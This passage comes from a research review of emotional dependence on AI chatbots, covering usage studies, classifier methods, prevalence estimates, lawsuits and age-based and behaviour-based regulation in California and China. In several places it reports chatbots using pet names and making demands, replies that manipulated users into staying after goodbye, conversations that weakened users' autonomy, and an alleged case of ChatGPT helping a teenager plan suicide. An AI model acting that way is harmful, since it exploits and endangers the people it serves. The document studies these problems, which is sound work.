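The researchers also tested 840 possible chains leading from people's perceptions of their companion to effects such as attachment or withdrawal. Nearly all were statistically significant in the survey, so the results do little to show which explanation is right. People who like their companion may simply have answered most of the questions favorably.

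### Whether practical use turns into emotional use

Suh and colleagues warn of a "drift" toward emotional use, in which people start with practical tasks and gradually bring their feelings to the chatbot. Their study can't show whether this drift occurred, because they asked about emotional use only in 2025. The bookkeeper, for example, may have been telling ChatGPT about her fears since the first day.

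The five-week experiment did record such changes. One participant had used ChatGPT for a podcast and some light research. By the fourth week, they were crying to it after a bad fight with their partner, and they cried again when saying goodbye at the end. But the researchers had asked for emotional conversations, so this person did not start them unprompted. People in the same group also became more comfortable discussing stress, health and social situations with AI, but not more comfortable seeking companionship from it.

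The Character.AI study gives some evidence of drift without such instructions. Among the 331 people who continued, the number who described their chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. But in a finer classification of the same descriptions, "supportive companion" rose only from 40 to 42 percent, and "tool, assistant, and system" fell only from 44 to 41 percent. Character.AI is also built around characters, so even its practical users may be more inclined than most to treat a chatbot as company.

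*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct argument that users drift into dependence. It compares the process to a friendship at work, in which two people first collaborate and later share something personal. For example, a user asks for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague who will receive it, and gets a sympathetic reply, which she remembers the next time she is upset.

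Their main evidence comes from the four-week ChatGPT trial, which measured whether people would rather talk to a human or AI about personal issues. Among participants assigned to personal topics, preference for a human fell by 10.3 percent and preference for AI rose by 11.6 percent. Among those who could choose their topics, the fall was 5.4 percent and the rise 9.5 percent. Preferences hardly changed among those assigned to non-personal topics.

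This suggests that personal conversations with a chatbot make people more willing to have more of them, which supports the second half of the argument but not the first. The people assigned non-personal topics most resembled practical users, and a month of daily conversations did not make them noticeably more inclined to turn to AI for support. But the researchers had chosen their topics, so they had less opportunity than ordinary users to change the subject. People also may not act on the preferences they state, and the revised analysis of the trial found no significant effect of assigned topics on how much people socialized.

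Shi and colleagues also cite an analysis of a Reddit community for AI companions, many of whose members had not been looking for a companion when they started using chatbots. But people who used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and never grew fond of it have no reason to join such a community, so the members' stories show that some practical users become attached, but not how common this is. To find out, researchers would have to follow new users' conversations from the beginning. Even OpenAI's three-month records of heavy ChatGPT users start with people who already had the habit.

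## Heavy users in the companies' own data

Most conversations with ChatGPT and Claude show little sign of emotion. Even among the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode, a small group had a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, might be unusually attached to it. But companies' records contain only what people typed or said, so they are better for finding emotional conversations than for finding people who are dependent on the chatbot.

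### How software finds emotional conversations

To study millions of conversations without having people read them, companies use automated classifiers. In these studies, a classifier is a language model with a question to answer about each conversation, such as whether the chatbot called the user "honey" or "sweetie". The researchers see the answers but not the conversations. (This is true of the studies, not of everything a company does. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a small team that does read disturbing chats.)

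Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used 25 classifiers to look for affective cues (signs of emotion or closeness) in conversations. Five broad classifiers cover loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem, problematic use and possible dependence. When one of these gives a positive result, narrower classifiers check for particular cues. Twelve of these cover the user's messages, six cover ChatGPT's, and two cover exchanges between user and chatbot.

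If someone writes that ChatGPT is easier to talk to than his friends, a broad classifier should detect possible dependence, and a narrower one should then record that he prefers the chatbot to people. The narrower classifiers don't run if all the broad ones miss the message.

The wording of the questions can also cause errors. The classifier for distress when ChatGPT is unavailable also counts frustration when ChatGPT fails "to serve the user's purpose", which could include a programmer's annoyance at broken code. The classifier for affectionate language counts appreciation, so it may flag people who are just being polite. And a woman who opens ChatGPT every evening because she is lonely, but only asks about recipes, may not trigger any classifier.

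Long conversations are also more likely to be flagged by mistake if one flagged message is enough to flag the whole conversation. If a classifier wrongly flags one message in 200, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 5 percent of conversations with ten messages but 63 percent of those with 200. Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so they could look more emotional just because they talk more.

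For the platform data, Phang and colleagues avoided this by using the model to classify each conversation as a whole. In the four-week trial they classified messages one by one, so they checked the results with a corrected score, which is the chance that a random sample of a conversation's messages would include a flagged one. If one message in 100 is flagged and the sample has ten messages, the conversation counts as 0.1 instead of 1. With this correction, the heaviest users scored relatively lower, but the overall pattern was similar.

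The researchers checked each classifier against a small set of example conversations. They expect some mistakes and treat the results as describing general patterns rather than any one conversation precisely.

### OpenAI's study of heavy voice users

The study by Phang and colleagues was the first large one of its kind. They ran about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations from late 2024. (OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) refers to "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions", which seems to count classifications instead of conversations.)

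They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk with ChatGPT aloud in real time. They counted someone as a heavy user if that person was among the 1,000 who sent the most voice messages on any day of the study. Anyone who qualified once stayed in the group until the end. They compared this group with a random sample of people who used the same voice mode.

In November 2024, 1,743 heavy users and 2,333 people in a comparison group answered a short survey. The two groups gave similar answers, but heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to expect to be upset if its voice or personality changed. Only a minority in either group considered it a friend or found it more comfortable than talking to people. The survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, so people who used ChatGPT only on their phones didn't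 see it, even though voice mode was at first available only on phones.

Heavy users differed from other users more in their conversations than in their survey answers. Their conversations triggered every classifier more often, a few of them over twice as often. As examples of these larger differences, Phang and colleagues cite ChatGPT using pet names, expressing desire and making demands. Some users may have asked it to talk that way, while others may have used it more because it did.

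The researchers then looked more closely at about 6,000 heavy users who held more than 80 percent of their conversations in English. For each cue, they calculated the share of each person's conversations that contained it. For most people, most of the cues were very rare, often appearing in less than 1 percent of their conversations. In the top tenth of users the cues appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

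The researchers ranked users separately for each cue, so the top tenth, about 600 people, may differ from one cue to the next. For example, someone may often ask for comfort without ever wanting a pet name. The study therefore shows that each kind of emotional use is concentrated in a few people, but not that one small group accounts for all of it.

About 400 people had both answered the survey and talked to ChatGPT mainly in English. Those who called it a friend sought support, expressed affection and described it in human terms more often than the others did. This suggests that the classifiers pick up real differences between users, though people can call ChatGPT a friend without needing it.

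### Three paths over three months

Phang and colleagues also followed heavy users over time. For each person with at least 14 days of use, which was roughly half the group, they calculated the share of each day's conversations that contained a cue, then fitted a straight line to these daily figures. They describe three paths:

| Path | Example (invented) |
|---|---|
| Falling | Pet names in 40% of conversations at first, 10% by the end |
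| Flat | Pet names in almost no conversations throughout |
| Rising | Pet names in 10% of conversations at first, 40% by the end |

Over three months, most heavy users' conversations stayed about as emotional or became less so, while a small group's became more emotional. This doesn't fit the idea that heavy use usually leads to increasingly emotional conversations, at least over that period, though it may have that effect on some people.

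The way people entered the study could explain some of the falling lines. For example, someone might have talked to ChatGPT for hours the day after a breakup, entered the heavy group that evening, and returned to normal over the next month. Some rising lines may be due to chance, because a person who has only two or three conversations a day can easily go from none with a cue to one. Even where the rise was real, the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or an event in the person's life caused it.

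The results also don't represent all ChatGPT use, because they cover only English conversations with one voice mode in late 2024 and exclude people who said they were under 18. In a separate set of 398,707 conversations, most cues appeared three to ten times as often in voice as in text. The four-week trial, where researchers decided who would use voice, found no such clear difference. People who want an emotional conversation therefore probably choose voice, so a study of voice users will include a larger share of them than a study of all users.

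### How many ChatGPT users may be attached

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of users active in a given week, and 0.03 percent of messages, show signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment". OpenAI was looking for exclusive attachment at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations, which is a much narrower criterion than showing an affective cue.

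ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. Gizmodo converted the shares to 1.2 million people and 5.4 million messages a week, an average of about 4.5 flagged messages per flagged person. If some people sent dozens, many others must have sent only one or two. The estimate may therefore include people who had a single bad night as well as those who depend on ChatGPT every evening.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million but gave no new figure for attachment. By September there were 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). If the share had stayed at 0.15 percent, that would be about 1.8 million people. But the share may well have changed, since both ChatGPT and its users have. OpenAI had warned that its later measurements might not be comparable with its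 earlier ones.

Because the condition is so rare, small errors can greatly distort the estimate. If OpenAI's software wrongly flags one in a thousand unattached users each week, false alarms alone would make up 0.1 percent of all users, or two thirds of the published figure. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. The software will also miss attached users who don't show it, so the true number could be higher or lower.

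OpenAI also reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable. They were not judging whether users were attached, so their agreement does not show how accurate the 0.15 percent figure is.

### Anthropic's data on Claude

In June 2025, Anthropic published a study of "affective" conversations, which it defined as personal exchanges that people start for emotional or psychological reasons. These include relationship advice, coaching, counseling, companionship and romantic role-play. The main sample was 4,459,238 conversations with Claude from spring 2025. Only 2.9 percent were affective, and less than 0.5 percent were companionship or role-play, according to BusinessGhana's *Low usage of AI for companionship*.

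Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) reports that long conversations that began as coaching or counseling occasionally turned into companionship. This is some evidence for the drift toward emotional use that Suh and colleagues suspect. But these users had already come with something personal to discuss, so it doesn't show that users drift from practical tasks to companionship.

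A later study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to measuring dependence. It searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for ones that might weaken users' autonomy by confirming false beliefs, replacing their moral judgment or making personal decisions for them. In one pattern, people repeatedly asked Claude what to write to someone they were dating and seemed to send its answers word for word.

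The researchers also rated attachment and reliance, because they expected both to make such problems more likely:

| Level | Attachment | Reliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | The user treats Claude as a tool for tasks | The user functions normally without it |
| Mild | The user enjoys it and has pleasant routines with it | The user checks it habitually or feels some discomfort without it |
| Moderate | It partly replaces human relationships | The user has difficulty functioning without it and is distressed when it is unavailable |
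| Severe | The user's sense of identity depends on it | The user can't get through the day without it |

"Moderate" reliance on this scale is close to emotional dependence, though it also covers people who need Claude for practical tasks. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about one in 300 conversations. Severe attachment and severe reliance were each rarer, but still appeared in more than one in 10,000. The share of conversations that might weaken the user's autonomy rose with attachment. Attachment was also among the factors most strongly associated with signs that the user's autonomy had already been weakened, such as the user regretting a message that Claude had written.

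Sharma and colleagues used one Claude model to discard irrelevant conversations and another to rate the rest. The first kept almost 90 percent of the conversations with a moderate or severe rating, so the study somewhat undercounts them. More than 95 percent of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a weak test because the scale has only four levels. A model that always answered "mild" would be within one level for every conversation except those the human rated severe.

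Among conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe potential to weaken the user's autonomy got a higher share of thumbs-up than usual. A company that relied on user satisfaction to find harmful relationships with its chatbot could therefore miss them. These conversations also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers note that the mix of people who give feedback may have changed.

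### Why the percentages can't be compared

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot in one week, and each has ten conversations of ten messages. Twenty of them show attachment, each in two messages of a single conversation.

| What the company counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Users in a week | 20 of 1,000 | 2% |
| Conversations | 20 of 10,000 | 0.2% |
| Messages | 40 of 100,000 | 0.04% |
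| Users in four weeks, if the same 20 people show attachment each week | 20 of 1,000 | 2% |
| Users in four weeks, if 20 different people do so each week | 80 of 1,000 | 8% |

One company could report 8 percent and another 0.04 percent, and both could be right. The share of conversations also doesn't show how many people are involved. If two people had all 20 of the conversations, the share of conversations would still be 0.2 percent, but the share of users showing attachment would fall from 2 percent to 0.2 percent.

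The published figures count different things and are shares of different totals. A later Anthropic analysis of one million conversations, described by the University of Michigan, found that about 6 percent sought personal advice, including on careers and money. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a document that an OpenAI employee gave to The New York Times.

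| Company | What counted | Base | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Possible heightened attachment | Users in a week | 0.15% |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Possible heightened attachment | Messages | 0.03% |
| Anthropic, spring 2025 | Any emotional or psychological purpose | Conversations | 2.9% |
| Anthropic, December 2025 | Severe attachment | Conversations | Between 0.01% and about 0.3% |
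| Anthropic, later analysis | Personal advice | Conversations | About 6% |
| OpenAI, document reported in November 2026 | Life advice | Conversations | About 15% |

The 2.9 percent figure for Claude is a share of conversations, not people, and it includes requests for advice about, for example, a difficult brother. Its being about twenty times ChatGPT's 0.15 percent therefore doesn't mean that Claude users are twenty times as attached.

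Even percentages with the same base can be hard to compare. About 12 percent of the advice conversations in the later Anthropic analysis were about relationships, or 0.7 percent of all conversations. Nearly half of the advice conversations in the OpenAI document were about relationships and other interpersonal problems, or about 7 percent of all conversations. ChatGPT users may discuss such problems more often, but the categories differ, and so does the mix of other uses. Software development made up about 40 percent of the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied. If programmers used Claude twice as much, the share of emotional conversations would fall even if no one became less attached.

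Studying an unusually emotional group can overstate how common emotional engagement is. *Emotional Attachment to ChatGPT Surged After GPT-4o, Reddit Study Finds* (2026) reports emotional engagement in at least 30.5 percent of Reddit complaints about GPT-5. People who were fond of the previous model had more reason to complain, so this figure is a poor guide to ordinary users.

### What the logs leave out

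Logs lack measures of most traits that researchers have linked to dependence, such as loneliness and attachment anxiety, and they don't include diagnoses. Some people mention these things in conversation, but they may differ from those who don't. Even age and gender are uncertain. In the usage statistics that OpenAI released in October 2026, age is self-reported and gender is guessed from first names (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Those statistics also leave out people who don't let OpenAI train on their conversations, some of whom may have opted out because they discuss private matters.

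Companies also can't see what happens outside the app. If a woman stops talking to ChatGPT for a month, she may have made friends, moved to Replika or become too depressed to type. If she talks to it for three hours every night, the company can't tell from its logs whether she is turning down dinner invitations to do it.

Privacy rules can keep information a company has out of a study. Sharma and colleagues could study only one conversation at a time, so someone who came back every night for a year would count as moderately or severely reliant only if a single conversation showed that reliance. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be "spread across messages, or buried within otherwise ordinary conversations", but its work on recognizing them covers self-harm and harm to others, not emotional dependence.

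### Why heavy users and dependent users are different groups

Phang and colleagues found that participants in the four-week trial who spent more time with ChatGPT tended to be more dependent on it and to show more affective cues. But the connection between heavy use and emotional use is loose. In the platform data, most of the heaviest voice users rarely showed any emotion toward ChatGPT. The day's top 1,000 users would also never include dependent people whose use is brief.

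Looking for emotional language instead of long hours only partly solves the problem of identifying dependent users. Participants who were lonelier at the start of the trial tended to show more affective cues, but the researchers saw no similar pattern among those with higher initial dependence scores. Safeguards triggered by these cues may therefore be better at reaching people who want company than people who can't do without ChatGPT.

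### What independent access would add

OpenAI employees analyzed the company's platform data, and two Anthropic employees, working with outside coauthors, led the study of Claude conversations. Both teams published their classifiers' instructions, so other researchers can criticize them and try them on other conversations, but they can't check the published rates without the original data.

The October 2026 release doesn't solve this. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026), its purpose is to help researchers study AI and labor. It contains only totals, based on a million messages a month, so researchers can't use it to follow one person over time or compare that person's messages with their questionnaire answers. The Stanford researchers who studied Character.AI, a companion chatbot, had to rely on donated chats.

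A better study would ask a random sample of users for permission to link their logs, including those from their first weeks, to questionnaires on dependence and loneliness. Phang and colleagues have already linked survey answers to conversation labels for about 400 people, so this is technically possible. The sample would have to include people the company's software had not flagged, because the software could miss most dependent users. If 40 percent of OpenAI's 1.2 million flagged users and 0.2 percent of its other users were dependent, the software would have flagged 480,000 dependent people and missed about 1.6 million.

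## Protections aimed at particular groups of users

Lawmakers and companies have mostly aimed protections at minors. China also requires companies to respond when an individual user shows signs of dependence. These protections leave most people free to use chatbots as they like. But age and personality are poor guides to who is dependent, and software that looks for dependence will mostly flag people who aren't dependent unless it makes very few mistakes. There is hardly any direct evidence on whether either approach reduces dependence.

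### The case for targeting

Serious dependence seems to affect a small minority of users. A few heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode had a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, and OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users might be unusually attached. For each user in that 0.15 percent, a time limit for everyone would also cover more than 600 others.

Some of those 600 would lose something they value. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) quotes Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer who moved to Chengdu for her first job and knew nobody her own age. She said she needed someone experienced who could tolerate her, "and AI did the work." She didn't consider herself very attached to it.

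Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, recommends safeguards that address documented harms without cutting children off from useful tools, and opposes age verification and blanket bans. People who support targeted protections can therefore still disagree about whether to target them by age.

### The lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

Most of the age limits followed the deaths of a few users. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become dependent on one of Character.AI's characters. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his suicide. OpenAI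 denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

These cases show why lawmakers acted, but not that teenagers are especially susceptible to dependence. Each complaint gives one side's account of one person, and the lawsuits leave out teenagers who used the same chatbot without trouble. Panzer (2026), in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, notes seven lawsuits in 2025 over psychological harm from ChatGPT, and most of those concerned adults, whom an age limit would not have protected.

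Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters by November 25. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day. The gradual approach makes sense if some teenagers were already dependent, because suddenly losing a companion can cause distress.

### California's two laws

California's governor approved the state's first law on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), on October 13, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. It excludes bots used only for things like customer service or technical assistance. A general-purpose assistant that remembers its users could therefore fall under the law, even if its maker doesn't market it as a companion.

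Some of the law's duties cover all users, but three apply only to "a user that the operator knows is a minor". The operator must tell the minor that they are talking to AI. At least every three hours during a continuing conversation, it must remind them to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. It must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

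According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, an earlier version of the state's chatbot law would have required break reminders for every user and limited the use of rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that also keeps people playing slot machines. The final law requires the reminders only for users known to be minors and drops the limits on rewards.

The extra protection applies only when a company knows that a user is a minor, which leaves a large gap. A 15-year-old who enters a false birth year gets none of it, and a company that never asks about age may know of very few minors.

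California closed much of this gap with a second law, SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. It is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. As Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*, companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. Adults will therefore receive those protections too if a company chooses not to check ages.

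A new California law imposes time limits for minors and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). According to the California Legislature's analysts, an earlier version required companies to notify a parent within 12 hours, but only if the child's account was connected to the parent's. That condition would leave out teenagers whose parents don't know they have an account.

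OpenAI supported the law. According to the California Assembly's analysis, trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it, calling its requirements too prescriptive and burdensome.

### Guessing users' ages

To determine a user's age, a company can ask for a birth date, demand an identity document, or estimate age from behavior. OpenAI began using the third method widely on January 20, 2026. *Our approach to age prediction* lists some of the signals OpenAI's software uses: how long an account has existed, the times of day when someone is active, how their use changes over time, and the age they give. If the software estimates someone is probably under 18, ChatGPT switches to a version with extra protections.

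TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults have ended up in the teenage version. They can leave it by confirming their age through Persona, an outside company that may ask for an official ID or a selfie video. The age estimate can also change later, so an account may move to the teenage version even if its owner has been using the adult one, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. Someone who confides in ChatGPT every night could find that it suddenly responds differently.

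If 90 percent of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are adults and the age-prediction software misjudges just 1 percent of them, nearly 11 million adults will get the version meant for teenagers. Requiring stronger evidence before classifying someone as a minor would reduce that number, but more teenagers would then get the adult version. OpenAI states in *Building towards age prediction* that it puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict.

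### Federal bills and other countries

In the US Congress, most proposals also concern minors. In June 2026, the House of Representatives voted 267 to 117 to pass a package of online-safety bills for young people. Stanciuc (2026), in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*, reports that the package lacks a duty of care, which senators consider essential. Such a duty would require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, rather than only follow specific rules. A Senate committee has advanced four other proposals, some of which cover chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The two chambers must agree on one text before any of this can become law.

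Individual senators have gone further on emotional dependence. John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the SAFE KIDS Act in June. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) quotes Curtis on the danger of chatbots "fostering unhealthy emotional dependence". In July, Andy Kim and Jon Husted proposed barring chatbots from romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

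Civil-liberties groups object to some of these plans. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, argues that another federal bill would take decisions away from parents who disagree with it. This is a drawback, since one family may want to forbid companion chatbots while another may have a shy son who uses one to practice conversations.

Outside the United States, Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika in February 2023, partly because the app did not check users' ages, and fined its developer 5 million euros in 2025. China has the most detailed rules on dependence.

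### What China's rules require

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies published rules on human-like AI services in April 2026, and the rules took effect on July 15. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that an earlier draft left unclear whether it covered only AI companions or virtually all chatbots. The final version covers services that provide continuous emotional interaction, such as companionship or emotional support. It excludes services that don't, such as customer service, work assistants and education.

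The rules target users by group and by behavior. The table follows the English translation in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*.

| User | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Shows signs of overdependence or addiction | Remind the user conspicuously, for example in a pop-up window, that the content comes from AI |
| Continues for more than two hours | Remind the user to pay attention to the time |
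| Shows extreme emotions | Respond soothingly and encourage the user to seek help |
| Clearly expresses an intention to self-harm, or faces major property loss | Intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Is a minor | Offer no virtual partners or relatives, and provide a special mode with options such as time limits and parental controls |
| Is under 14 | Also obtain a guardian's consent for any other companion service |
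| Is elderly | Give guidance on healthy use, display risk warnings prominently, and respond promptly to requests for help |

News reports have treated the first two duties as one. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) describes a reminder every two hours for users who seem addicted. In the translated text, the reminder applies to anyone who uses a chatbot continuously for more than two hours, whether or not they are dependent.

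The rules require only a mild response to dependence. A company that detects it must display a reminder, but doesn't have to contact anyone except in an emergency. The draft required a human to take over the conversation in extreme cases, but the final rules do not. The article on reminders doesn't define overdependence, so companies have considerable freedom to decide whom to flag.

Reminding users that the chatbot is software will probably not help many of those who are attached to it, since they already know this. It could help someone who has begun to believe that a real person is answering, but it does not give lonely users any other company.

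The final rules dropped a ban on simulating older people's relatives. In Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), Wang Zhechen, a psychology researcher at Fudan University, said that children and older adults are more prone to emotional attachment to AI. That may be true, but the survey of older adults in Guangzhou can't confirm it because it had no younger comparison group. Guidance and warnings are easier to justify on this evidence than a ban.

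In a 2026 article on precise regulation in a Sun Yat-sen University journal, Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin criticize the rules because they identify vulnerable groups by a single criterion, and propose considering users' mental condition as well. This would cover a depressed 35-year-old, whom rules based on age overlook. But a company would have to find out that he was depressed, by asking him or inferring it from his conversations. Most depressed users are also probably not dependent.

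### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a company uses software to check 1,000,000 users, of whom 0.15 percent are dependent. (That figure is OpenAI's estimate for possible heightened attachment, which isn't quite the same as dependence.) The software flags 90 percent of the dependent users (its sensitivity) and correctly doesn't flag 95 percent of the other users (its specificity).

1. There are 1,500 dependent users. The software flags 1,350 of them and misses 150.
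2. There are 998,500 other users. The software wrongly flags 5 percent of them, or 49,925.
3. It therefore flags about 51,300 people in total, of whom 1,350, or 2.6 percent, are dependent.

The software classifies 95 percent of users correctly, yet about 97 percent of its alarms are false, because the users it should not flag far outnumber those it should. The next table shows how the result changes with fewer errors or a different group of users, with sensitivity held at 90 percent.

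| Dependent users | Specificity | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged users who are dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 95% | 1,350 | 49,925 | 2.6% |
| 0.15% | 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 0.15% | 99.9% | 1,350 | about 1,000 | 57% |
| 5% | 95% | 45,000 | 47,500 | 49% |

The last row, whose 5 percent figure is invented, could describe a companion app on which dependence is much more common than on ChatGPT. The same detector would be far more useful there, so a company can't assume that a detector that worked well on a companion app will work as well on a general-purpose assistant.

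Mild responses are reasonable with the first detector. If ChatGPT suggests a break to 51,300 people, the roughly 49,900 who don't need one lose a few seconds. If it writes to their parents or partners, roughly 49,900 families get a false and possibly frightening message. Even at a specificity of 99.9 percent, more than four in ten of those messages would be wrong.

Repeated checks increase the number of users wrongly flagged. A company that checked everyone weekly with a test of 99.9 percent specificity would wrongly flag about 5 percent of nondependent users at least once in a year, if the errors were independent from week to week.

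The company could narrow this group with a second check, privately asking the 51,300 flagged users a few questions, such as whether they have tried to cut back and failed. If this check were as accurate as the first and its errors were unrelated to the first's, about 3,700 people would remain, a third of them dependent. The company could offer them more help, but it would miss 285 dependent users instead of 150. The errors would probably overlap, however, since someone who exaggerates in conversation may also exaggerate in a questionnaire.

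It still makes sense to act on a clear statement that someone intends to kill themselves, because a false alarm does much less harm than a death, and an explicit statement is stronger evidence than a pet name. China's rules reserve contacting others for emergencies, which fits this reasoning better than alerting a contact over dependence alone would.

### How well targeting fits the evidence on susceptibility

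Traits are too weakly linked to dependence to identify most of the people who need protection. Among Chinese users of companion chatbots, the correlation between loneliness and dependence was 0.19. If both scores followed bell curves, a safeguard for the loneliest fifth of users would reach only about a third of the most dependent 5 percent. More than nine in ten of the people it covered would not be in that most dependent group.

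Age is no better a guide to susceptibility among adults, and there is still no good direct comparison of adults with teenagers. The best case for age limits is therefore that children are less able to judge a risk for themselves, and that the law already protects them from many things it lets adults choose. This holds even if teenagers are no more susceptible than adults. But an abrupt cut-off is crude, because a dependent user may lose every safeguard on turning eighteen even though nothing about their use of the chatbot has changed.

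Reminders triggered by long sessions also miss many people. The heaviest user in the ChatGPT trial averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so a reminder after two or three hours would hardly ever have appeared to any participant, however dependent. Someone who opens a chatbot 60 times a day for two minutes each time wouldn't see one either. People who enjoy an evening of role-play would see it often, whether or not they were dependent.

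Looking for signs of dependence in conversations avoids some of these problems, but it reduces users' privacy. Even if the company intervenes only with the 1,500 dependent users in the example, its software has to examine the conversations of all one million users to find them. A gay teenager who has told only a chatbot about his sexuality might reasonably fear the questions his parents would ask after an alert. If he stops confiding in the chatbot, the software also can't detect when he is in danger.

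Protections can also hurt the people they are meant to help. A user who is told that his behavior "shows signs of addiction" may feel ashamed and hide his use from friends who could help. Someone with high attachment anxiety may take a sudden change to cooler replies as a rejection. Neither effect has been well studied in chatbot users, but both are good reasons to word a response gently, for example by asking how the person is doing outside the chat instead of labeling their behavior.

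### Whether the measures work

The rules are too recent for anyone to know their long-term effects, and some of the planned data won't help much. From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention on how often they referred users to crisis services and how they handle users' suicidal thoughts. They don't have to report how many users are dependent, or whether minors who saw a break reminder took a break.

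China's rules immediately led three large companies to withdraw companion features from their general-purpose apps, an effect regulators may not have intended. Tencent removed its service from Yuanbao on June 30, and Alibaba's Qianwen and ByteDance's Doubao followed on July 15. Doubao gave users three months to move their data to its sister app, Maoxiang. The rules let adults have virtual partners, so the companies did more than they had to. They may have decided that checking ages and monitoring emotions was not worth the trouble. The fines alone would hardly have worried them, since the maximum is about $30,000 (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026), but authorities can also order a service to close.

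Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years. She told the Associated Press that she cried for days after losing him and never got to say goodbye. Other users tried to recreate their companions by uploading old conversations to different apps. Sixth Tone reports that many users moved from Doubao and Qianwen to several other chatbots, which began requiring ID checks. Nobody has shown whether the people who moved became less dependent, or whether those who gave up found other company.

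Protections for minors have a longer history in video games than in chatbots. In 2019, China limited minors to 90 minutes of online play on most days. David Zendle and colleagues analyzed billions of hours of play for a 2023 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* and found no credible evidence that heavy play became less common after the limit. Their data did not separate minors from adults, so they could have missed a decline among minors. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that a legal time limit changes how long people play games or talk to chatbots.

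Companies could test their own measures fairly easily. When software flags someone as possibly dependent, a company could randomly choose between a break reminder, a conversation about the person's life offline and no special response, then compare dependence scores three months later. Anyone in immediate danger would have to get help regardless. For age limits, researchers could compare people just under 18 with people just over it. Because the two groups are close in age but have different access, a clear difference in dependence would suggest that the limit matters, provided the younger group hasn't lied about its age.

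## Protections that apply to every user

Universal protections change a chatbot for everyone, so a company doesn't have to work out who is susceptible. The main argument for them is that some design features affect ordinary adults. In experiments, manipulative replies kept people talking longer after they said goodbye, and a month with a chatbot tuned to seek a relationship left people sadder when the conversations ended. It is much less clear which safeguards would reduce emotional dependence. Reminders that a chatbot isn't human, which some laws already require, may even make lonely users feel worse.

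### Why protect people who seem to be at low risk

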